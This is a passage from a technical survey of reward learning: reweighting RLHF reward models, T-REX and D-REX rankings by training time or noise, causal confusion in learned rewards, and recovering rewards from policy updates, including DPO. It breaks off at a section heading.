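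Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and dislike them beyond that. The initial policy mostly writes summaries of 50 to 90 words, with a few of up to 130. A reward model with a single weight for length learns to score longer summaries higher, and training the policy against it pushes summaries well past 100 words. The usual protection is to penalize the policy for moving too far from its initial version, which keeps summaries in the range where the reward model is accurate but also limits how much they can improve.

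Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. Each comparison counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is than the first one to write both of its answers:

weight = [π_now(winner) / π_first(winner)] × [π_now(loser) / π_first(loser)]

Existing comparisons can be reweighted without asking people new questions. If the current model is three times as likely to write each of the two answers as the model that produced them, the comparison counts nine times. In the example, this gives more influence to the few comparisons between summaries of more than 100 words, and the reward model's weight for length can turn negative.

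These weights can become extreme. If two 100-word summaries are compared and every word in them is 5% more likely than before, the comparison gets a weight of about 17,000, and a handful of such comparisons can dominate the fit. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this effect but makes the correction incomplete. A power of ½, for example, lowers that weight to about 130. Weighting also can't correct for summaries over 100 words if the first model never wrote any, because the data contain no comparisons of them.

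Recalculating the reward model after every change to the policy would take too much computation, so the method recalculates it in stages, with many policy updates in between. On a summarising task and a chatbot task, the method performed significantly better than standard training with a fixed reward model and than several alternatives, including one that retrains the reward model on samples from the current policy.

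Several methods from 2026 update the reward model more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds a small component that takes in feedback from the policy. Only this component has to be trained, which makes it practical to update every round. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy is a language model that judges answers by writing critiques, and a second model scores those critiques. The second model's scores become unreliable as the critiques change during training. Each round therefore first updates the second model on the data that has human feedback, then uses it to score critiques for the rest.

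*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's latest answers. At every step, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. One part of the reward model learns the group's average reward, and another part learns to separate the answers more clearly relative to that average. The updated reward model then scores the answers for the policy's next update. This keeps the reward model's training current with the policy's answers, but the training signal comes from the reward model's own scores. If it already gives higher scores to summaries that are too long, sharpening its distinctions could strengthen that bias.

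Collecting new choices throughout training avoids that risk, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) returns to this approach. New choices update the reward model, which immediately guides the next change to the policy. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but led to worse results. A small change to the policy's update rule, which the paper calls an "affirmative nudge", prevented it without worsening the results. Versions that updated the policy directly from the choices, with no reward model, did better than training with a fixed set of comparisons but were not competitive with the full method. A simulator made the choices in these experiments, so they don't show how well the method works with people whose standards change as the answers get better.

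## Treating later episodes as better ones (2019 onward)

An observer who ranks later episodes above earlier ones doesn't need an evaluator, but how many of these comparisons are correct depends on what "the learner keeps improving" means.

### Three meanings of improvement

The phrase can stand for three different claims about an earlier policy πₖ and the next one, πₖ₊₁:

- **Expected return:** J(πₖ₊₁) > J(πₖ).
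- **Every episode:** any episode that πₖ₊₁ can produce has a higher return than any episode that πₖ can produce.
- **Every state:** from every state s, following πₖ₊₁ earns at least as much on average as following πₖ, and it earns more from at least one starting state.

If every episode improves, the expected return J rises, because an average rises when all the possible values do. J also rises if the policy improves in every state, because J is an average over starting states. No other implication among these three kinds of improvement holds. A delivery robot's expected return can rise while it loses the ability to get out of a field it now seldom enters, and a better policy can score lower on an unlucky run than a worse policy does on a lucky one. Even if every new run beats every old one, the robot may have become slightly worse at crossing one alley, as long as it gains more elsewhere.

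Theory supports the claims about expected return and about every state, but only for idealised updates. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a guarantee that covers every state and action, but it applies to "soft" values, which add a bonus for acting randomly, so the ordinary return can still fall. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that the expected return never falls if each step of its algorithm is exact, but then approximates those steps from a finite sample. According to a theorem in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an update needs enough episodes for the real improvement to outweigh the estimation error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* points out that people and many reinforcement learning algorithms don't improve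 constantly.

Ranking individual episodes by date assumes that the learner improves with every episode, which almost no learner does. In practice, the ranking only has to be right often enough to learn the reward function.

### T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts from trajectories ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network r̂(s) that scores single states, so the observer doesn't need to know which actions the learner took. The network is trained on pairs of trajectories with the Bradley–Terry loss, where the ranking replaces a person's choice and a trajectory's return is the sum of its state scores. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a new policy on r̂.

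Twelve trajectories give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for training a neural network, so T-REX samples thousands of pairs of short clips from them and gives each clip the rank of its whole trajectory. This adds some wrong labels, since a good run can contain a bad moment. For most of the Atari games, the clip from the better run never starts earlier in the game than the clip from the worse run. Without this rule, the late part of a bad game might be labelled worse than the opening of a good one. The rule also favours reward functions whose output rises as a game goes on.

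T-REX is designed to do better than the behaviour it learns from. Suppose the observer sees runs with one, two and three deliveries, ranked from worst to best. A program that imitates these runs will learn to make at most three deliveries. A reward that increases with each delivery fits the ranking and gives a run with ten deliveries a higher score, even though the data contains no such run.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition under which this is sure to work for a reward that is linear in its features, with absolute weights summing to at most 1:

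J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_φ is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the best policy and the one trained on the learned reward. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 in a single state is enough to add 10 to the right-hand side. Poor demonstrations increase the left-hand side, which helps a learner early in training, but they also make it harder to keep ε small.

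Given 12 demonstrations ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best of them in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. It scored nothing in Hero, a maze game with several goals. In Pong the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs.

### Ranking by training time alone

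Brown and colleagues also tested whether timestamps could replace the true ranking. They trained three simulated robots with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved the policy after every five updates. Each saved policy produced one trajectory of 1,000 steps. They then gave T-REX the worst of these trajectories, and in later stages a larger set that included better ones. The table shows how far each robot travelled:

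| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order | PPO with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
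| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

Of the eight rows, time order did better than the true ranking in four and worse in four, and it beat the best demonstration in seven. However, the conditions were favourable, because the researchers chose the trajectories by their true returns, which an observer wouldn't know, and five updates separated each policy from the next. They also added the simulator's usual penalty for large motor forces to the learned reward.

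In another test, they put the nine trajectories from Hopper's first stage in their true order, then randomly swapped neighbours to introduce errors. T-REX coped with errors in up to about 15% of the pairs, or roughly five of the 36, and got gradually worse beyond that.

Human rankings of the Atari demonstrations contained more errors. Majority votes by online workers matched the true order for 88% of pairs in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, including Beam Rider, where the votes were 63% accurate. In Enduro it scored almost nothing, compared with 587 with the true ranking.

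Random swaps spread errors across the whole list, so they don't reproduce the one-sided errors that ranking by time causes when a learner gets worse for a while.

### Why neighbouring episodes make weak labels

Even a learner whose expected return rises without exception produces many wrong labels. Suppose its expected return grows by 1 point per episode, and the returns of single episodes vary around that value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The difference between two episodes d apart then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.1. The later episode is better with probability

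P = F(d / 7.1)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also gives the figures for a learner that gains only 0.1 points per episode:

| Episodes apart | Gain of 1 per episode | Gain of 0.1 per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 51% |
| 5 | 76% | 53% |
| 10 | 92% | 56% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 61% |

An observer who compared only neighbouring episodes would get 44% of the labels wrong at the faster rate. Across all 4,950 pairs from a hundred episodes, 5% of the labels (about 245) would be wrong, which is well within what T-REX tolerated on Hopper. Averaging over many episodes of each policy also helps, but the observer would need 400 episodes from each of two neighbouring policies to make their comparison 99.8% reliable.

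A single wrong label can do real damage when there are few others. Take again the robot whose true reward is 1 per delivery and −2 per collision. Episode A had 2 deliveries and 3 collisions, B had 3 and 1, and C had 4 and 2. The logistic update for "B beats A" moved the weights from zero to (0.25, −0.5). In truth B also beats C, by one point, but C came later. With time order as the label, Δφ is C − B = (1, 1), and the current weights give this outcome a probability of p = σ(−0.25) = 0.44. The update is

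w = (0.25, −0.5) + 0.5 × 0.56 × (1, 1) ≈ (0.53, −0.22)

With these weights, one delivery makes up for more than two collisions, although it should make up for only half of one. A robot maximising this learned reward would accept two extra collisions to make one more delivery, which lowers its true reward by 3 points. More training on the same labels can't fix this, because the label that C beats B is wrong under the true weights.

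### Wider gaps and softer labels

The simplest remedy is to compare only episodes that are far apart. If the observer of the faster learner drops every pair less than 20 episodes apart, 3,240 of the 4,950 pairs remain, and on average fewer than one of them should be mislabeled. This works while the learner is improving quickly. It doesn't help with a learner that improves for sixty episodes and then collapses, because many of its widely spaced pairs are mislabeled too.

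Another remedy keeps the close pairs but gives them less influence. Seita's essay *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* notes that an ambiguous pair can count half for each side, as ties did for Christiano and colleagues. Any other probability works the same way. If q is the chance that the later episode is better, the update becomes

w ← w + η(q − p)Δφ

When the weights start at zero, a pair of neighbouring episodes with q = 0.56 moves them about a ninth as much as a pair 20 episodes apart with q = 0.998.

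Soft labels help only when the data also include more reliable pairs. If the robot's two comparisons both get a label of 0.56, the weights are about (0.06, −0.02). They are much smaller than before, but a delivery is still worth 2.4 collisions. The observer also has to guess q, because q depends on the rate of improvement and the spread of the returns, both measured in the reward the observer is trying to find.

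### Rankings made with noise

Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), by Brown, Goo and Niekum, makes a ranking from a single policy instead of from the learner's history. It first trains a copy of the demonstrator by predicting the demonstrator's action in each state. It then runs the copy with different probabilities ε of taking a random action at each step, and ranks runs with lower ε above runs with higher ε. T-REX learns a reward from that ranking.

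The assumption is now that random actions make performance worse. Suppose the copy picks the best action with probability β, and there are many actions to choose from. The share of suboptimal actions is then

1 − β(1 − ε)

With β = 0.7, the share of mistakes rises from 30% without noise to 65% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. In the tests on two robots and seven Atari games, returns fell almost steadily as the noise increased, although a larger share of mistakes doesn't necessarily lower the return. On the robots, the program also discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which helps in the same way as requiring a wider gap in time between episodes.

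D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong. In HalfCheetah it scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. Some of the success on Atari may come from a preference for staying alive. An agent rewarded only with +1 for every step reached about three quarters of the D-REX score in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, but it scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where doing nothing can prolong a game indefinitely. D-REX agents also sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards, until the researchers added recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last.

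A ranking shows which run is better but not by how much. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that with three ranked trajectories, the pairwise loss is lowest when the middle one's predicted return is exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same spacing as 0%, 50% and 100%. The argument also applies when episodes are ranked by training time. If a learner improves quickly and then levels off at episode 50, the loss still pulls the predicted return of episode 50 towards the midpoint between those of episodes 1 and 100.

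Chen and colleagues measured the real relationship on ten tasks by adding noise to trained policies. Performance followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness depended on the task. Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), works in four steps:

1. It learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations with adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's.
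2. It runs the policy at many noise levels and scores each run with the rough reward.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to those scores, which smooths out their errors.
4. It trains a new reward so that each run's total matches the height of the curve at its noise level.

They also added noise while learning the rough reward, so that it would be reliable for clumsy behaviour as well. The table shows how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one:

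| Robot | D-REX | D-REX with SSRR's data | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, most of the gain came from better data. On Ant, the same data made D-REX worse, and the data helped only when combined with the regression on the curve. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 1.8 to 2.1 times as high as those trained on D-REX's. For both methods, the researchers used whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which no observer could do in practice.

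Ranking episodes by noise instead of time has its own weaknesses. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), the same three researchers note that how much harm a random action does depends on whether it comes at a critical moment, and that noise may not produce every kind of bad behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

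### Whatever changes with training can pass for the goal

All of these remedies deal with labels that are wrong or too coarse. The main objection to ranking by time applies even if every label is right. As a robot's skill changes during training, its tyres also wear down, the season changes and its odometer reading goes up. Any of these predicts which of two episodes came later.

Suppose the delivery robot's features also include the odometer reading, in hundreds of kilometres, and that it stood at 1, 2 and 3 in episodes A, B and C. With time order as the label, the same two updates now give weights of (0.5, −0.25, 0.5). The odometer has the same weight as the deliveries, so a robot trained on this reward could earn points by driving without delivering anything. An evaluator who correctly preferred B to C would have brought the odometer's weight back to zero. Evaluators sometimes prefer the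 earlier episode, which breaks the link between the odometer and the label, but labels based on time order always favour the later one.

Checking the reward on new pairs from the same history doesn't expose the problem, because the odometer predicts those labels perfectly too. Wider gaps in time make the problem worse, since more things change between distant episodes than between neighbouring ones. In the Atari games, Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives as a precaution, so that the network couldn't read them off the screen. In his lecture slides *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown lists overfitting to spurious correlations as a weakness of T-REX and notes that it learns only a single most likely reward.

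Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in simulated robots. They recorded 324 runs of an expert policy with varying amounts of noise, and a program labelled all 52,326 pairs correctly by their true returns. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but the policies trained on them mostly failed:

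| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher than the expert under the learned reward, so poor training of the policy can't explain the failures. In the reaching task, high rewards had been weakly correlated with fast joint movement, and the arm learned to spin. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward increased as the signed distance decreased, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

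Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was relevant to the task. When a simulated evaluator mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, accuracy on new pairs stayed high but the policies got much worse. Adding a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour led to even worse results.

In what they call a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, but the reward still led to poor behaviour. An observer who relies on timestamps can't collect new comparisons this way, because there is nobody to ask.

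They produced most of the runs in their experiments using noise rather than training time. When they used runs from saved stages of training in the reaching task, the results were no better. The partial exception was HalfCheetah, where the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one once there were at least 7,140 comparisons. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. T-REX's test of time order used HalfCheetah and two other robots that only had to move forward, so its success is weak evidence about tasks with more complicated goals.

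Later work adds information to the comparisons to try to separate the causes of a preference from coincidences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people also give a reason for each choice. If the preferred box in every comparison is both large and red, a stated reason about size keeps the reward from favouring a small red box over a large blue one. This significantly reduced confusion between causes and coincidences compared with existing methods.

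The same problem affects reward models for language models, which may learn to reward an answer's length or style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. This raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal description of an answer into a part that should affect the reward and a part that shouldn't. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar split and proves that it succeeds under certain conditions.

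Reasons and tie labels both depend on a person or language model knowing what matters in the task, and timestamps don't contain that knowledge. An observer could combine the histories of several robots that started on different dates, which would separate skill from the season but not from the odometer reading, because that rises during training in every robot.

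## Recovering a reward from one policy improvement (2019)

A reward learned from a ranking by date can track the season instead of the goal, because the ranking records only which episode in each pair came later. Policies contain more detail, such as how often the delivery robot turns left at a fork. If it turns left more often than it used to, the season can't be the reason it prefers left, because the season is the same whichever way the robot turns.

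Jacq and colleagues use this detail. They illustrate the problem, which they call learning from a learner, with a board game. Alice learns the game by playing against her grandfather. Bob watches, but he doesn't know the rules or speak their language. He sees only how Alice's strategy changes until she can beat her grandfather, who is no expert himself. Jacq and colleagues ask whether Bob can work out the aim of the game and then play better than both players.

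T-REX needs only the order of the episodes. Jacq and colleagues instead assume that the learner updates its policy by a particular rule. Given two successive policies, they invert this rule to compute a reward under which it turns the first policy into the second.

### Soft policy improvement

A learner can estimate the value of each action under its current policy π₁. If it then always picks the action with the highest value, its expected return can't fall. But this greedy policy never tries other actions, while real learners keep exploring. An observer would also see which action is best, but not by how much.

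Jacq and colleagues therefore use a softer step, in which the learner maximises its return plus α times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how random the choices are. It is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and highest for one that picks every action equally often. The soft value of an action includes the entropy of later choices:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Q(s′, a′) − α ln π₁(a′ | s′)]

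Here the environment determines the next state s′, and π₁ picks the next action a′. On average, −ln π₁(a′ | s′) is the entropy of π₁ in s′. The new policy is

π₂(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1/α, but its values assume that the learner will carry on with its old policy after the current action. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, proved that the step never lowers the soft value of any action in any state, provided the number of actions is finite and the values are exact.

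### Running the step backwards

The observer knows π₁ and π₂ and wants R. The derivation has five steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the formula for π₂ and multiply by α:

   α ln π₂(a | s) = Q(s, a) − α ln Z(s)

2. Write f(s) for −α ln Z(s), which depends on the state but not on the action. The left side is then Q(s, a) + f(s). Adding f to every soft value has the same effect as replacing the reward with

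   R̄(s, a) = R(s, a) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)]

   because the f(s′) inside the next value cancels the one subtracted here. So α ln π₂ is the soft value of π₁ under the reward R̄.

3. As a soft value, it has to satisfy the equation that defines soft values:

   α ln π₂(a | s) = R̄(s, a) + γE[α ln π₂(a′ | s′) − α ln π₁(a′ | s′)]

4. Since π₁ picks a′, the average of ln π₁ − ln π₂ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two policies in the next state:

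   α ln π₂(a | s) = R̄(s, a) − αγE[KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′))]

5. Move the divergence to the other side:

   **R̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγE[KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′))]**

The right-hand side depends only on the two policies, α, γ and the transition probabilities. R̄ differs from the true reward R only by reward shaping, with α ln Z(s) as the potential. Jacq and colleagues also prove that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the objective includes entropy, so R̄ and R have the same optimal policy under that objective.

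If the observer has the wrong value for α, R̄ is off by a constant factor. This doesn't change which actions earn the most reward, but it does change how much the reward counts relative to entropy when the observer trains on it.

### A fork, and a choice before the fork

In the town with a single fork, the robot went left in 15 of its first 50 episodes and in 45 of the next 50. If we treat these as two successive policies, the chance of going left is 0.3 under π₁ and 0.9 under π₂. The episode ends after the fork, so there is no next state and no divergence term. With α = 1, the recovered rewards are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for left and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for right. Their difference is 2.20, the correct value.

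π₁ plays no part in this answer. It wouldn't matter even if the robot came back to the same fork after every choice. With γ = 0.9, the divergence of 1.03 would then add 0.93 to both rewards and leave the difference at 2.20.

The old policy matters when different actions lead to different places. Suppose that before the fork the robot can either park, which earns 1.5 points and ends the run, or drive on to the fork, where left earns 2.2 and right earns 0. Without discounting, the best plan is to drive on and turn left. But under π₁ the robot turns left only 30% of the time, so the soft value of driving on is 0.3 × 2.2 plus an entropy of 0.61, or 1.27. This is less than the 1.5 from parking, so after the soft improvement the robot drives on only 44% of the time.

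An observer who took ln π₂ itself as the reward would conclude that parking is best. The divergence term corrects this by adding 1.03 to the reward for driving on:

| Plan | True return | Sum of ln π₂ | Sum of R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1.5 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Drive on, turn left | 2.2 | −0.92 | 0.11 |
| Drive on, turn right | 0 | −3.12 | −2.08 |

In the last column, every plan falls short of its true return by about 2.09 points, the potential at the start. The robot estimated the value of the road ahead from its earlier, worse driving there. The divergence is large exactly where its driving has changed a lot, so the term corrects for that outdated estimate.

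The shaping ties R̄ to the original environment. If the true reward depends only on the state, an observer can separate it from the shaping by fitting a state-only reward and a shaping term that sum to R̄. In deterministic environments this recovers the true reward up to a constant.

### An improvement that lowers the return

Because soft policy improvement raises return plus entropy, it can break the monotonic-improvement assumption, which Jacq and colleagues themselves make.

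Suppose the robot at the fork turns left 99% of the time. With α = 1, its next policy turns left 90% of the time. The expected return falls from 2.18 to 1.98, but the entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.33, so their sum rises from 2.23 to 2.31. An observer who ranked the two policies by date would conclude that right is better than left. The inversion still gives a difference of 2.2 in favour of left, because the robot followed the assumed rule.

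The theorem requires a correct model of the learner's update, but the update doesn't have to improve the learner's performance. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) makes this explicit for several agents that learn at once. The inversion works even when an update leaves an agent worse off, which can happen because each agent adapts to the others' previous behavior while they are changing too.

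They tested the method with two agents in a 3 × 3 grid that updated their policies about ten times. Depending on the agent and the task, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.59 with the true ones. Part of this correlation arises because the two types of reward in the experiment were similar. The estimates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.47 with the right type, but also 0.40 and 0.32 with the wrong one.

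### Learners that stay close to their previous policy

Many learners limit how far each update can move them. Instead of a bonus for entropy, they pay a penalty of α times the divergence from their previous policy. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) gives the resulting step, which multiplies the old probabilities by the exponential of the values:

π₂(a | s) ∝ π₁(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

If the task has only one step, Q is just the reward, and taking logarithms gives

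R(s, a) = α ln[π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)] + α ln Z(s)

The last term is the same for every action in a state. In longer tasks, the five steps above still work with π₂/π₁ in place of π₂, and the divergence term does not change.

This step never lowers the return. The learner could avoid the penalty by keeping its policy unchanged, so it changes the policy only if the gain in value exceeds the penalty. The robot that already turned left 99% of the time would now do so 99.9% of the time.

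The same behaviour therefore implies different rewards under different update rules, and two policies alone aren't enough to identify which rule the learner used. When the share of left turns goes from 30% to 90%, soft improvement implies that left is worth 2.20 points more than right. For a learner held close to its old policy, the difference is ln(0.9/0.3) − ln(0.1/0.7) = 3.04, because such a learner needs a larger reward difference to change that much. The gap between the two rules is even wider for a robot that turns left 90% of the time and doesn't change. Soft improvement still implies a difference of 2.20, while the other rule implies that both directions are worth the same.

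Language models made the one-step formula well known. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of maximising a reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref. They treat the whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action. The best policy π for a reward r then satisfies

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

This is the formula above, with the reference model as the old policy and the penalty weight β in place of α. (This β is not the one in the Boltzmann policy.) In a one-step task, a single exact update reaches the optimum, so π is both the next policy and the best one.

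Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for a different purpose. Nobody observes two policies. Instead, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. That leaves a loss that contains nothing but the two models:

−log σ(β ln[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β ln[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)])

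Training π on this loss fits a reward and its optimal policy at the same time, without a separate reward model. An evaluator provides the evidence about what is better, whereas in learning from a learner that evidence comes from how the learner's policy changes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula as Jacq and colleagues intended, to recover a reward from a model's checkpoints. Feng, Gao and colleagues took a small language model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and used the logarithm of the ratio of the two checkpoints' probabilities as a reward for other models. Reinforcement learning had raised the small model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 28.5% to 51.3%.

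A stronger model can learn more from how a weaker model changed during training than from the weaker model's final behavior. A larger model started at 56.7% accuracy, already above the trained small one. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when it imitated the small model, but rose to 63.1% when it trained on the reward from the small model's change. The same method raised another model from 72.5% to 77.6%.

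This observer had an easier task than Bob because it could look up the exact probability of every word under both policies. The two models still don't determine the scale of the reward, since a large reward with a strict penalty produces the same two models as a small reward with a lenient one. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust their own penalty during training.

According to *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), the reward is more accurate when the earlier policy used for comparison is a previous version of the trained model itself. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the two policies should not be so far apart that general differences obscure the task-related ones, or so close that there is hardly any signal.

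In a task with many steps, the one-step formula doesn't necessarily recover the reward. *From r to Q\** (2024) points out that DPO's original derivation equates the value of an action with its reward, which is wrong when each word counts as a separate action. Oh and colleagues study agents that use tools or browse the web, where the response to an action is partly random. They find that, for a fully trained policy, β times the logarithm of the ratio is the optimal advantage under the penalised objective. This differs from the reward only by a shaping term, which the two policies alone don't determine.

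### When the observer sees only trajectories

Bob can't look up Alice's probabilities. He sees only her moves, grouped by the policy she was using at the time. For this case, Jacq and colleagues replace each part of the theorem with an estimate:

1. For each of the K policies, fit a model π̂ₖ that makes the observed actions as probable as possible, with a term that keeps it from becoming too deterministic.
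2. For each pair of successive policies, fit a function ρₖ(s) to the values of ln[π̂ₖ(a | s)/π̂ₖ₊₁(a | s)] at the actions the learner took under πₖ. A least-squares fit settles on the average, which is the divergence.
3. Set the initial reward to the logarithm of a policy that imitates the last trajectories.
4. Adjust the reward R_φ until it explains every improvement at once, by minimising

   Σₖ Σ (α ln π̂ₖ₊₁(a | s) + αγρₖ(s′) − R_φ(s, a) − fₖ(s) + γfₖ(s′))²

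   where the inner sum runs over the transitions recorded under πₖ.

All improvements share the same R_φ, but each has its own shaping function fₖ, because the potential α ln Z(s) depends on the policy that the learner is improving. The observer takes the next states from the recorded data, so it doesn't need a model of the environment.

Step 3 uses imitation because, without it, the fit in large environments got stuck in solutions that didn't generalize to states outside the data. The starting point follows from the theorem, since if the learner had stopped changing, the divergence would be zero and the reward would be α ln π up to shaping.

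The method handles rare actions poorly because its formula contains the logarithm of a probability. If the learner takes an action 1% of the time and the data contain fifty visits to that state, the chance that the action never appears is about 60%. If it never appears, the best-fitting probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, which is one reason for the extra term in step 1. The problem also occurs with language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that improbable words make the raw difference in log-probability between two language models a poor reward, and reweights the differences to make them usable.

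Caliskan and colleagues offer a way to check the recovered reward. The observer uses it to predict the learner's next policy, then compares the prediction with the actual policy. If the predicted log-probability of every action in every state is within δ of the real one, then after some shaping the recovered reward is within αδ(1 + γ) of the true one. With α = 0.3, γ = 0.96 and δ = 0.1, that is at most 0.06 points. But one badly predicted rare action can loosen the bound. If its predicted probability is 0.5% and its true probability is 1%, δ is 0.69 and the bound rises to 0.41 points. The bound also assumes that the learner makes soft improvements.

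### The grid world

Jacq and colleagues first tested the theorem in a small deterministic grid, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.96. The learner started with a policy that chose every action equally often and made one exact soft improvement. The observer knew both policies and the grid's transitions:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Learner, first policy | −19.7 |
| Learner, second policy | 0.72 |
| Observer, trained on the recovered reward | 5.68 |
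| Best possible | 5.68 |

The observer recovered a reward from one poor policy and one mediocre one, and that reward led to the best possible behaviour. A state-only reward did equally well and matched the true reward up to a small constant. This confirms the algebra, but the learner followed the assumed rule exactly and the observer had nothing to estimate.

A harder test gave the observer only 1,000 state–action pairs from each policy and the wrong α, 0.7 instead of 0.3. It also used four types of learner, and the observer treated all of them as if they made soft policy improvements. The table shows averages over ten runs:

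| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Improvements observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer does at least as well as the learner, whichever algorithm the learner uses. This is a generous reading of the Q-learning result, where the observer's average was lower, although the gap is small compared with the spread between runs.

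Q-learning fits the model badly because it moves each value only part of the way towards its target. If the robot at the fork starts with both values at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, its first left turn raises the value of left to 0.22. It then goes left 55% of the time, and an observer who assumes a full soft improvement infers a difference of 0.22 points instead of 2.2. Soft value iteration doesn't evaluate the old policy exactly either, but it updates every action in every state at once, so each immediate reward counts in full from the first step. This may be why the observer did much better with it.

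Jacq and colleagues made the random improvements by interpolating between the uniform policy and the optimal one. Every policy the observer saw was therefore already biased towards the optimal policy, which made the test easier than the word "random" suggests.

### Simulated robots

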